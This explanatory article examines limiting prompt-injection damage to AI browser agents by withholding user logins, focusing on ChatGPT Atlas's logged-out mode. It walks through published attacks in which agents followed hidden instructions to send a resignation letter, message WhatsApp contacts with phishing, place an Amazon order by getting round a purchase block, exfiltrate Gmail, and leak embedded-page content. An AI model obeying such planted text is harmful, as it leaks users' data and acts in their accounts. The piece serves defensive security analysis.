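# Running AI Browser Agents Without the User's Logins to Limit Damage from Prompt Injection

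## How browser agents come to act with a user's accounts

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf, for example to compare flight prices, fill in a form or clear an inbox. Some of these agents work inside the browser the user already has open, where the user has probably signed in to a mailbox, a bank, several shops and an employer's systems. The agent can then do most of what the user could do in that browser. Anyone who redirects the agent can do the same, and a stranger can attempt this just by putting text on a web page. One way to limit the harm is to run the agent in a browser that holds none of the user's logins.

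### The agent's loop and the user's session

A browser agent is built around a large language model, the same kind of program that produces a chatbot's replies. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) list the other parts as a memory of earlier steps, tools that fetch information or change something, and an environment to act on, which here is the browser. The agent's software gives the model the user's request and the current page, as text, a screenshot or both. The model picks one action, such as opening an address, clicking a button or typing into a field. The software carries out the action and gives the model the resulting page. This repeats until the model reports that the task is done or stops to ask the user something.

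A browser agent chooses its steps as it works, instead of following a sequence that a programmer wrote in advance. Kim and colleagues list this among the differences between agents and older software. It makes agents useful, because an agent that finds a flight sold out can look for another one, but it also makes them vulnerable, because anything on a page can change what the agent does next.

OpenAI built an agent of this kind into ChatGPT Atlas, a browser it launched in October 2025 and retired in August 2026. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent as viewing pages and taking actions in the user's browser, including clicks and keystrokes, just as the user would.

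The agent needs no password for any of this, because of the way websites remember people. The web's basic protocol treats each request as unrelated to the one before, so a site needs some way to recognise a returning visitor. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, a reference page for web developers, sets out the usual method:

1. The user sends a name and password to the site's server.
2. If they are correct, the server replies with a cookie, a small piece of data that contains a session ID.
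3. The browser stores the cookie and attaches it to later requests to the same site.
4. The server checks the ID and, if it is still valid, returns the user's own version of the page.

*Cookies and Session Management*, from the University of California, Berkeley's computer security course CS 161, explains that the server keeps a table matching each session token to a user. The user's signed-in state is called a session. It can last long after the visit that began it. MDN notes that some browsers restore sessions when they restart, so even cookies meant to be temporary may last indefinitely.

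The server recognises a logged-in user by the session ID in the cookie. MDN warns that a criminal who steals a session ID can appear to be logged in as the victim and take control of a bank account. Careful sites therefore mark the cookie so that scripts on the page cannot read it. This doesn't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent doesn't need to read the cookie. When it opens the mail site, the browser attaches the cookie automatically and the inbox appears.

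The same-origin policy, another long-standing browser protection, stops one website from reading or acting on another site's content. For example, a forum page cannot read the mailbox open in the next tab. But the policy constrains the code inside web pages, while an agent operates the browser from outside them, as a person does, and can read one tab and type into another. University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with built-in agents. In four of them, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), text planted on one page could make the agent read content from other sites on the attacker's behalf.

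### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text planted in content the agent reads, which the agent follows as if the user had written it. Suppose a baker posts a bread recipe and adds, in white letters on a white background, a line telling any AI system to end its summary with a joke about ducks. A user asks a browser agent to summarise the recipe, and the summary ends with a duck joke. The mechanism would be the same if the hidden line told the agent to open the user's mailbox and forward the latest bank statement.

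Attackers can put such a line in many places. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says any web page, embedded document, advertisement or dynamically loaded script could contain one. OpenAI's list for Atlas also included emails and attachments, calendar invites, shared documents and social media posts.

Developers expect prompt injection to remain a problem because of how language models process text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary form field and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets a visitor's input as a command. Developers can't build the same guarantee into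 a language model, because it receives their instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). They can label the untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, but David C regards these measures as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology inherently lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely did.

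OpenAI reached much the same view of its own product, writing in the December 2025 post that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company had trained a second model to attack the Atlas agent, letting it test each attack in a simulation and revise it before the final attempt. One attack that this model found began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

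Filters for malicious text have a poor record against determined attackers. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time, and participants in a 500-person competition defeated all of them. Part of the difficulty is that an injection can look like ordinary text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email, written as routine correspondence about restructuring materials, that worked in half of the tests with one particular user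 request. To catch it, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

Models have become much harder to hijack since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5, in which no attack on browser agents succeeded across 129 test scenarios with two extra layers of protection switched on. Without those layers, the success rate was 3.7%. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for the previous model. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a further improvement on an external test of injections hidden in content. These results weaken any argument that rests on agents being easy to fool. Still, zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with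 a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even on the generous assumption that real attacks resemble a random draw of the test scenarios.

### How often an attack succeeds, and how much it can do

The chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does afterwards are separate quantities, and developers can reduce either one without touching the other. Some invented numbers make the difference plain. Suppose 1% of the injected pages an agent meets succeed in hijacking it, and the agent meets 50 such pages a year. If each page is an independent trial, the chance of at least one success in the year is

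1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39, or about 39%.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hijack costs the user $2,000 on average when the agent has the user's logins and $20 when it does not. The expected number of hijacks is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 a year, so the expected loss is $1,000 a year with the logins and $10 without them. The chance of at least one hijack in a year is 39% in both cases. A model ten times as resistant would lower that chance to about 5% and the expected loss with the logins to $100 a year. Using the more resistant model without the logins would lower the expected loss to $1 a year, because the two reductions multiply.

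Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. VentureBeat reported figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt (57.1% with safeguards). If the attempts had been independent, it would have passed 98% by the twentieth, so some situations evidently resisted repeated attacks. The formula therefore overestimates the risk when an attacker keeps retrying in the same situation, but it correctly shows that a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high rate over a year of use.

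As a side effect, withholding the logins can reduce the number of attacks the agent encounters, because an agent that cannot open the user's mailbox never reads the malicious emails in it. The agent remains just as easy to hijack through injections on the open web.

Access to a user's accounts changes the agent's reach, meaning everything a hijacked agent can read, change or send in a given setup. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that an agent able to do most of what a user can do in a browser could do equally broad damage, such as forwarding a sensitive email, sending money or deleting files in the cloud. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, distinguishes what an agent can access, do and contact from its "effective blast radius", the harm still possible with security controls in place. In the guide's example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts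 replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records, and they may leave by another permitted path. Confirming only the final action therefore protects less than it seems to, and the guide advises limiting what the agent can read as well as what it can send.

David C repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an agent reading a web page should have no right to open the user's mailbox, because the page's unknown author has none.

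### Taking away one ingredient

Willison, who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, has given the best-known argument for restricting what an agent has access to instead of trusting it to spot attacks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written;
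- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry stolen data.

An agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out can follow instructions hidden in that content to collect the data and send it to an attacker. Willison has little faith in products that promise to detect such attacks, remarking that catching 95% of them is "very much a failing grade" in web security. He advises users to avoid combining the three capabilities altogether.

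A browser agent's job is to read strangers' pages, so the untrusted content has to stay. Outside communication is nearly as hard to remove, because opening a web address sends that address to whoever runs the site, and the address can contain stolen text. Security researchers call this kind of theft data exfiltration, and Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can be used for it. That leaves the private data, and in a browser most of it is behind the user's logged-in sessions.

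Meta turned the idea into a design rule in October 2025. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session (here a single run of the agent, not a website login), until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
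- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

A task that needs all three properties requires supervision, for example by having a person approve the agent's actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing state, such as deleting a file or placing an order, even when nothing is stolen. Willison welcomed the addition because the trifecta describes only data theft.

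One of Meta's worked examples is a research assistant that browses the web. It has to read arbitrary pages [A], and it has to fill in forms and send requests to arbitrary addresses [C], so the designer gives up [B]. In Meta's example, the designer runs the browser in a restrictive sandbox, an environment walled off from the rest of the computer, "without preloaded session data". The designer also limits the agent's access to private information beyond the initial prompt and tells the user how their data might be shared. The agent still has whatever the user types into that prompt, even when the browser has no cookies.

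Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a job. It could begin as the research assistant does, browsing without private data, and then make a one-way switch to internal systems once its outside communication is off. The attack works only if untrusted text can get the agent to access private data and send it outside, and the switch prevents the sending.

Meta wrote that a prompt injection would have no meaningful impact on an email assistant that had [A] and [C] but not [B] and ran in a test environment with no sensitive data. Willison disagreed about the general case. In an addition to the post on the Rule of Two, which he quoted on a discussion forum (simonw, 2025), he objected that Meta's diagram marked this combination as "safe", even though an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm without access to private data. Willison has the stronger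 argument. An agent with no logins can still submit forms and post text on sites that don't require an account, and Meta lists misinformation in the agent's answer among the outcomes its rule does not prevent. Removing logins mainly reduces the risk of the most severe consequences, which are the ones the rule is meant to prevent.

There are four common ways to withhold the logins:

- **Logged-out mode:** the agent runs in the user's own browser but uses none of its existing cookies, as Atlas allowed.
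- **Separate profile:** the agent gets a browser state with its own cookies, history and storage, apart from the user's everyday browser.
- **Cloud browser:** the agent drives a browser on a remote computer run by the provider.
- **An account made for the agent:** the agent signs in under an identity of its own, with only the permissions that someone has granted to it.

Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, called the logged-out approach "very smart" and already well tried. His own coding agents often open websites in an automated browser that has no access to his logged-in sessions. With a dedicated account, unlike the other arrangements, the agent does hold a login, and anyone who hijacks the agent can use whatever that login gives access to. For company agents, OpenAI recommends distinct identities with short-lived credentials, each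 scoped to the task. None of these measures covers a connected app, such as a mailbox the user has linked to the AI account, because the agent can reach it without a browser cookie.

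## The logged-out mode in ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI offered a logged-out mode in Atlas from the browser's launch on 21 October 2025 until its retirement on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) describes a Mac browser with ChatGPT built in. Plus, Pro and Business subscribers could switch on agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicked and typed for them. New users signed in to ChatGPT when they first opened Atlas, and could import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history. The post lists logged-out mode among the agent's safeguards, as a way to limit its access to sensitive data and the risk that it would act as the user on websites.

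### What the mode withheld

According to the launch entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, an agent in logged-out mode would not use any pre-existing cookies or be logged in to any of the user's online accounts without the user's specific approval. *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT's Atlas Browser*, by Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, describes an agent in this mode that went to gmail.com and landed on the login page.

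The definition covers only cookies that existed before the task began. Websites could presumably set new ones while the agent worked, since online shops commonly use a cookie to remember a visitor's basket. If the user signed in to a site partway through, the agent could use the new session from then on.

Some limits applied in both modes. According to the release notes, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions. It also could not access other apps, the computer's files, saved passwords or autofill data. Blocking saved passwords was important for logged-out mode, because a hijacked agent could have used them to sign in.

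OpenAI claimed only a modest benefit for the logged-out mode. Its help page, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, says the mode helped reduce the risk of attackers getting past the company's safeguards to reach the user's data or act as the user on logged-in sites.

### How a user chose it

To start the agent, the user opened the "Ask ChatGPT" sidebar, picked agent mode from a menu and described the task. Zenity Labs found that a control then appeared with two options, "logged in" and "logged out". The user's first choice became the default for later agent runs. OpenAI's help page doesn't list a default for the first run.

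A user whose first agent task is an order from a grocer where they already have an account would naturally choose logged-in mode. If the same user asks the agent a month later to compare holiday cottages on a dozen unfamiliar websites, a task that needs no account, the agent will visit those sites with access to the user's mailbox unless the user remembers to change the setting.

As a middle option, users could start logged out and sign in only to the sites that the task required. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) hints at this when it says that the mode let the agent "start tasks" without being logged in. OpenAI did not explain what counted as specific approval. The agent could not use saved passwords, so users probably had to fill in the login page themselves.

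*We let OpenAI's "Agent Mode" surf the web for us* (Orland, 2025), a hands-on test for the technology site Ars Technica, describes such a handover. Orland asked the agent to note the songs playing on a Pittsburgh radio station and add them to a Spotify playlist. The agent found the station's website, asked Orland to log in to Spotify, and then built the playlist. Orland doesn't say which mode the agent was in, but the same pause would have worked in logged-out mode.

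After a sign-in of this kind, a hijacked agent could have tampered with the user's playlists but still could not have opened the user's bank account. But if the user signed in through a Google account, as many sites allow, the login would probably have left a Google session in the agent's browser that would also open the user's Gmail. This is an inference from how such logins usually work, and OpenAI's help page does not cover the case.

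### OpenAI's advice

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, explained the two modes the day after the launch, in a post that Willison quoted. Stuckey recommended logged-out mode whenever the user didn't need to act within an account. Stuckey considered logged-in mode most appropriate for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites", where the risk of prompt injection was lower. Asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than asking it to review the user's emails and take whatever actions were needed.

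Narrow tasks give an injection less opportunity. If the user tells an agent to do whatever their emails require, following instructions in an email is part of its task, which isn't true when it is filling a shopping cart. But the advice about trusted sites left a gap, because a trustworthy grocer's site may still publish text written by strangers. OpenAI described logged-in mode as letting the agent use the sites where the user was already signed in, and did not say that the agent was confined to the site the task concerned. Instructions in a malicious product review on the grocer's site could therefore, in principle, have led the agent to the user's mailbox.

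The November post on prompt injections suggested logged-out mode for tasks such as holiday research. OpenAI's December 2025 post on hardening Atlas repeated the general recommendation and added the middle option of limiting access to the specific sites users signed in to during the task. That addition largely fixes the weakness in Stuckey's advice, because an agent that starts logged out and signs in only to the grocer has no mailbox session that instructions injected through the review could exploit.

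### Changes between October 2025 and March 2026

The release notes from launch to 10 March 2026 mention logged-out mode only once, in the launch entry. Several later entries nevertheless changed what the agent shared with the user, or what logged-in mode could reach:

- **28 October 2025:** agent tasks got a clipboard of their own, separate from the user's.
- **18 December 2025:** users could create several profiles under one ChatGPT login, each with its own cookies, bookmarks and history.
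- **15 January 2026:** users could import "site data" from Chrome, including cookies.
- **24 February 2026:** the agent became more persistent at repetitive tasks, such as going through hundreds of emails to extract action items.
- **10 March 2026:** users could sign in with several ChatGPT accounts, each with its own browser profile.

Logged-out mode would presumably not have prevented a clipboard attack demonstrated in the first days after Atlas launched, because the attack needed no login. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune report, describes a web page whose buttons contained hidden commands that copied a malicious link to the clipboard. When the agent clicked one, the link replaced whatever the user had copied, and the user might later paste the link and end up on a phishing site (a fake page that collects passwords).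 OpenAI separated the agent's clipboard from the user's five days after the article appeared, though the release notes do not connect the change to the article.

Profiles gave users a second way to keep their logins from the agent. A user could have made a profile with no accounts in it and run the agent only there, although the release notes describe profiles as a way to keep work, school and personal browsing separate.

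At launch, the data that Atlas could import did not include cookies, so new users would generally have had to sign in to each website again, and the agent could use only the sessions they had created in Atlas. From January, people moving from Chrome could import their existing cookies and might be signed in to many sites from the start. This made Atlas more convenient, but it also made the choice between logged-in and logged-out mode matter more.

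The February change concerned work that the agent could do only with a login. Extracting action items from hundreds of emails is a narrower request than the one Stuckey warned about, because the user isn't asking the agent to act on them. But the agent must still read a large amount of text from strangers while signed in to the user's mailbox.

### What stayed within the agent's reach

Logged-out mode removed the user's website sessions, but the agent still ran under the user's ChatGPT account and on their computer.

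The first was the ChatGPT account. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* guide to data controls and privacy, Atlas's incognito window signed the user out of ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI's definition of logged-out mode covers only the agent's access to websites. The conversation in which the user gave the task presumably stayed in the user's account. This did not necessarily let the agent open old conversations, because the rule against existing cookies should have left it signed out on ChatGPT's own website too.

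Atlas also had two kinds of memory, which users controlled separately. ChatGPT memories came from chats on any device, and the launch notes say the agent could neither read nor write them. Browser memories were notes about the user's browsing. OpenAI's help page says that if the user had turned them on, the agent could use them to learn about sites the user had visited before. The definition of logged-out mode doesn't exclude browser memories, so the agent could probably still use them in that mode.

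OpenAI's examples of browser memories include notes that a user is planning a trip to Big Sur or regularly looks at two speciality tea shops. Filters were supposed to keep out identity numbers, bank details, passwords, addresses and medical records. If the agent did have these notes in logged-out mode, an attacker who hijacked it could have made it send some of them out, for instance in a web address. Leaking the notes would have done much less harm than leaking a mailbox, but a list of someone's recent interests would help a fraudster write a convincing email.

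Websites could probably also see the user's home IP address, although neither Zenity Labs nor OpenAI says so. Zenity Labs contrasts Atlas, which ran the agent in the user's own browser, with OpenAI's earlier agent, which used a browser on a remote computer. A logged-out agent in Atlas would therefore ordinarily have had the same IP address as the user. A site the user had visited before could have used that address to guess who was behind the visit, even without a cookie.

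Finally, the agent had access to whatever the user had typed. A request to find a plumber might include a street address, and a request to compare insurance might include a diagnosis. Users could also write standing instructions for the agent in Atlas's settings, such as preferred sources and required steps.

### Tainted memories

In October 2025 the browser-security company LayerX reported an attack it called "tainted memories", which used the longest-lasting login in Atlas, the one to ChatGPT itself. The attack relies on cross-site request forgery, an old technique in which a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site. The browser attaches the visitor's cookie for that site, so the site treats the request as the visitor's own.

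LayerX describes an attack in which a user who is signed in to ChatGPT clicks a link to a malicious page. The page sends a forged request that writes hidden instructions into ChatGPT's memory. The instructions take effect the next time the user asks ChatGPT something. Because the memory is tied to the user's account, they also take effect when the user signs in on other browsers and computers.

LayerX demonstrated the effect on someone using ChatGPT to write software. The tainted memory led ChatGPT to include a line in an otherwise ordinary script that fetched code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT displayed a warning, but it was easy to miss. LayerX says that the attack can "execute remote code", but in this demonstration the user still had to run the script. The company withheld the technical details to keep others from copying the attack, which also makes its claim harder to check.

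The flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser. LayerX considered Atlas users more exposed because Atlas kept them signed in to ChatGPT by default and blocked few malicious pages. In its test of 103 real attacks, Atlas stopped 5.8%, compared with 47% for Chrome and 53% for Edge. LayerX sells this kind of protection, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

LayerX does not discuss logged-out mode, but its description of the attack suggests that the mode would not have stopped it. The user, not the agent, clicked the link in an ordinary tab, where the ChatGPT cookie was present. The instructions then took effect in an ordinary chat, which the mode did not govern either. The mode might have helped if a logged-out agent had opened the malicious page, because the browser should then have had no ChatGPT cookie to attach, and the forged request would have failed.

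Zenity Labs planted a memory in an ordinary ChatGPT session, then asked Atlas a harmless question and found that the memory shaped the answer. The researchers warned that an attacker could hijack Atlas this way. The test shows that memories carried over into Atlas chats, but it doesn't clearly show that they reached agent mode. According to the launch notes, the agent could not read memories in that mode.

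### Whether users should have had to choose

Willison approved of logged-out mode but objected to making users decide when to use it. He said logged-in mode was "where things get scary" and called the decision an unfair burden to place on almost any user. Zenity Labs agreed, arguing that decades of experience show that relying on users for security decisions is dangerous. It was particularly concerned that Atlas remembered the first choice, because an unaware user who started in logged-in mode would probably stay there. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that most people who download AI browsers don't understand what they are sharing.

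Atlas's other protections depended on the user too. Willison (2025) wrote on launch day that the main defence seemed to be expecting people to watch the agent constantly. Stuckey then described a "watch mode", which was meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user didn't keep the tab in view. Willison tried it on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on a banking site, but the agent carried on at both while he used another application. Orland saw it work in Gmail, but complained that having to keep the tab in view defeated the purpose of handing over the task.

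OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* describes a switch that let companies turn agent mode on or off for their staff, but lists no setting for requiring employees to use it logged out. The page recommends running trials with non-sensitive data and without production credentials, the logins to a company's live systems.

In *Cloud Compute Atlas*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI was counting on users not to take stupid risks, but thought this was fine because companies should be free to offer products that allow such risks, provided that people know about them and avoid them. OpenAI's November post made a milder argument under the heading "Let users decide", saying that the company explains the risks of certain features so that users can make informed decisions. There is also a practical case for leaving the choice to users. Srini Devadas, a computer scientist at MIT, told Fortune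 that an assistant needs access to the user's data and privileges to be useful. Mowshowitz observed that people who have to watch the agent and enter information by hand save little time.

Users know better than OpenAI whether a task needs an account, but they can't know which pages will contain an injection. A user who wrongly picks logged-out mode soon reaches a login page and can correct the mistake, but one who wrongly picks logged-in mode may never notice. This is a good reason to start every task logged out and let the user add a site when the agent asks for it. That default would have preserved the freedom that Mowshowitz defended, though users would have had to repeat some sign-ins. Atlas already had the features needed for this, but it carried over the user's earlier setting, so safety depended on the first choice.

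No usage figures for logged-out mode have come to light, so it is unclear how many people followed OpenAI's advice. The closest available figures cover Atlas as a whole and do not separate the two modes. According to data from the security company HUMAN Security, cited by the marketing news site PPC Land, Atlas accounted for 20.3% of measured web traffic from AI agents in May 2026, compared with roughly 47% for Perplexity's browser, Comet.

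### Retirement

OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026 that it was ending Atlas, less than nine months after the launch. Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) linked the decision to three browser updates that the company released the same day. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says the company was moving the agent's abilities into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, to support a more capable browser there. The notice does not mention logged-out mode, but it lists "account login support" among the improvements.

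Atlas stopped working a month later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* tells former users to sign in to their websites again in a new browser. It also warns that uninstalling Atlas may not delete its cookies or browser memories, so some of the sessions that logged-out mode kept from the agent may have remained after Atlas was removed.

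## Attacks that worked through the user's open accounts

Security researchers have published attacks that hijacked Atlas and several competing agents while people were using them. In most of these attacks, the damage happened in an account where the user was already signed in. No researcher reported repeating a complete attack with the agent logged out, so the effect of withholding logins is mostly inferred from the sessions that each attack used. If the user's task didn't need the session that the attacker exploited, the user could have withheld that login from the agent without losing anything.

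### WhatsApp messages and an Amazon order

*Grand Theft Atlas*, published by the security company Zenity days before Atlas shut down in August 2026, describes two attacks that began with a comment under a popular post on X. In both, the user asked the agent to do something routine, such as sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread. The researchers' comment sent the agent to a website they had built, where further instructions took over the task without the user having to click on anything.

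In the first attack, the agent opened WhatsApp Web, read the user's contact list and sent a phishing message to every contact. The messages came from the user's account, so the recipients had more reason to trust them than messages from a stranger.

This attack needed a browser that the user had already linked to their WhatsApp account. In *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) describes WhatsApp Web as already open in the browser. Closing the tab would probably not have helped, because the agent could open the site itself and the user would still be signed in. In an unlinked browser, WhatsApp Web shows a code for the user to scan with their phone, so a logged-out agent would have found no contacts and no way to send a message.

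In the second attack, the agent put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, and the order went through on the user's card. OpenAI had blocked the agent from pressing the final purchase button. That block held, but Zenity's researchers got the order placed through another way to buy that was available in the Amazon session.

The attack needed a signed-in Amazon account with a saved card. A logged-out agent could have filled an anonymous basket, but Amazon generally asks for an account at checkout. Atlas didn't let the agent use saved passwords to sign in, and the agent would have had no card or saved address.

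Signing up for a newsletter doesn't require WhatsApp or Amazon, so a user who followed OpenAI's advice and stayed logged out would have avoided both outcomes with almost no inconvenience. X tends to show signed-out visitors little of the discussion under a post, though, so a logged-out agent might never have seen the comment in the thread, or might have asked the user to sign in to X. If the user had done so, the hijacked agent could have posted on X in the user's name, but it still couldn't have used the user's WhatsApp or Amazon accounts.

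Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. OpenAI replied on 17 February, acknowledging "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". Zenity says there is no patch, because the attacks use the agent's intended ability to read pages and act on them. Antipov reports that OpenAI confirmed it had later strengthened Atlas and extended the same measures to the browser features of the ChatGPT app. These accounts could both be true, since better safeguards can make an attack succeed less often without changing what the agent can access. Neither Zenity nor Antipov reports repeating the attacks after the changes.

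Zenity calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser it has tested. Antipov reports that Michael Bargury of Zenity said products from Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity proved more vulnerable. Zenity has a commercial interest in such findings, and CTech, an Israeli technology news site, notes that the company had announced a $125 million funding round that same week. Zenity published full videos of both attacks, which show that each worked at least once, but it gave no success rate.

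### When the task itself needs the mailbox

In OpenAI's December 2025 demonstration, a malicious email made an agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent used the user's logged-in mailbox both to read the attacker's email and to send the letter. A logged-out agent could have done neither, but it also couldn't have set up the out-of-office reply. In the same post, OpenAI recommended a middle option, signing in only to the sites a task requires. That would not have prevented this attack, because the task required the mailbox. The user could have gotten most of the help more safely by having a logged-out agent write the reply for them to paste into the mail settings.

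OpenAI responded by training a new version of the agent's model against such attacks, releasing it to all Atlas users, and strengthening the safeguards around it. The model that found the attack could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies absent from the company's human testing and from outside reports. It had an advantage over real attackers because it could read the agent's private reasoning after each simulated attempt. Zenity reported its WhatsApp and Amazon attacks 20 days after OpenAI announced the update but did not say when it ran its tests, so they may have involved the older version.

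SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, again drawing on Zenity's research, describes a more damaging attack on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. It started in a similar way, when the user asked Claude to summarise their latest emails and one of them contained hidden instructions. The attack copied the contents of the user's Gmail inbox to the attacker's server. It could also share every file in the user's Google Drive with an account the attacker controlled.

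The researchers then took over accounts on Slack and X, which the user didn't need to have open in the browser. An attacker can request a sign-in code or password reset from such a service, which emails it to the user, and the hijacked agent then passes it to the attacker. Many websites treat access to someone's email as proof of identity, so signing the agent in only to Gmail limits the damage much less than a user might expect.

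If the user had run the extension in a separate profile with no logins, Claude would have found a Google sign-in page instead of the malicious email, but the user would also have got no summary. SecurityWeek says that Zenity reported the findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, that Anthropic classed them as "informative", and that they remained unpatched in August.

A password manager is an even more valuable account to an attacker. CTech briefly mentions another Zenity demonstration, in which a malicious calendar invitation got Perplexity's Comet to access local files and steal credentials, and the researchers compromised the user's password manager account. Running the browser without a password manager session would have protected the stored logins, but not the local files, which can be accessed without a website login.

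### Stealing content from another website

A hijacked agent can also copy what a website shows the user and send it to someone else, which does harm without changing anything in an account. Many web pages contain smaller pages from other sites, such as advertisements, maps or payment forms. The same-origin policy prevents the outer page and the embedded page from reading each other. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) examined whether agents preserve that separation.

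The two University of Washington researchers tested seven products in late January and early February 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas (with and without agent mode), Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity's Comet. They ran the tests by hand on their own websites and used no real users' data.

Their test pages described a fictional Alice and the animals she likes. In one test, the outer page contained "I like cats" and a page embedded in it, from a different site, contained "I like horses". The researchers then asked the agent which animals Alice likes, and an answer that included horses showed that it had read the embedded page. They counted a behaviour as present if they saw it once, and tried at least three times in new chats when an agent failed or refused. The results therefore show what each agent sometimes does, but not how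 often.

Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet read embedded pages from other sites. They could also type into forms, which gives an attacker a way to get the content out. Brave, Edge and Firefox would not read embedded pages or type into a page.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed the theft on Atlas. When the user asked the agent to summarise a page, instructions on the page told it to include an embedded page from another site in its summary and to enter the result in a form that submitted itself. Atlas did so, which sent the other site's text to the researchers' server. The attack also worked in reverse, with an embedded page taking content from the page around it. A University of Washington news release compares this to an advertisement on an email site copying the user's emails.

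The researchers studied what an attacker could do once an injection had worked, not how to find strong injections, and they deliberately used a simple one on Atlas. As a rough check, they also told the agents to take any actions that a page specified. Atlas followed the page's instructions, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. For those three, the researchers showed only that the agent could read the other site's content and type into a form, which are the preconditions for a theft.

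#### Why the theft depends on a login

An embedded page is usually worth stealing only if the user is signed in to the site it comes from. An attacker gains nothing by having an agent copy a bank's public home page, which anyone can open. The bank's server returns the page with the user's balance only when the browser sends the user's session cookie. Pages reachable only from the user's own network are an exception, because they may contain private information without requiring a login.

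When the malicious page embeds the sensitive one, the sensitive site must also allow other websites to embed it. Many such sites refuse, which leaves an empty frame in the attacker's page. The browser must also send the sensitive site's cookie when loading the embedded page. Restrictions on these third-party cookies often prevent that, so the frame shows a login page or the public version. Roesner and Kohlbrenner accept that embedded pages on the modern web therefore generally contain no secrets.

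The opposite direction is more worrying because it needs neither condition. The user opens their webmail as usual, the browser sends the cookie, and the inbox appears with an embedded advertisement beside it. If the advertisement contains a working injection, the agent can copy the inbox.

One of the study's smaller tests comes closest to an experiment on logged-out mode. A test page displayed the word "pigs" if the user's browser held a certain cookie and "cows" if it did not. All the agents could see the personalised version, but Atlas in agent mode could do so only after the researchers switched it to "logged in". The agents could also read text the user had typed into a page, including a password hidden behind dots, with the same exception for Atlas. These results support OpenAI's description of what logged-out mode withheld, and show that it also withheld half-completed forms.

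The researchers ran their main Atlas tests in the logged-in setting and did not report repeating the theft in the logged-out one. A logged-out agent could presumably still have followed the instructions and submitted the form, but the attacker would have received only the version of the page that any visitor can see.

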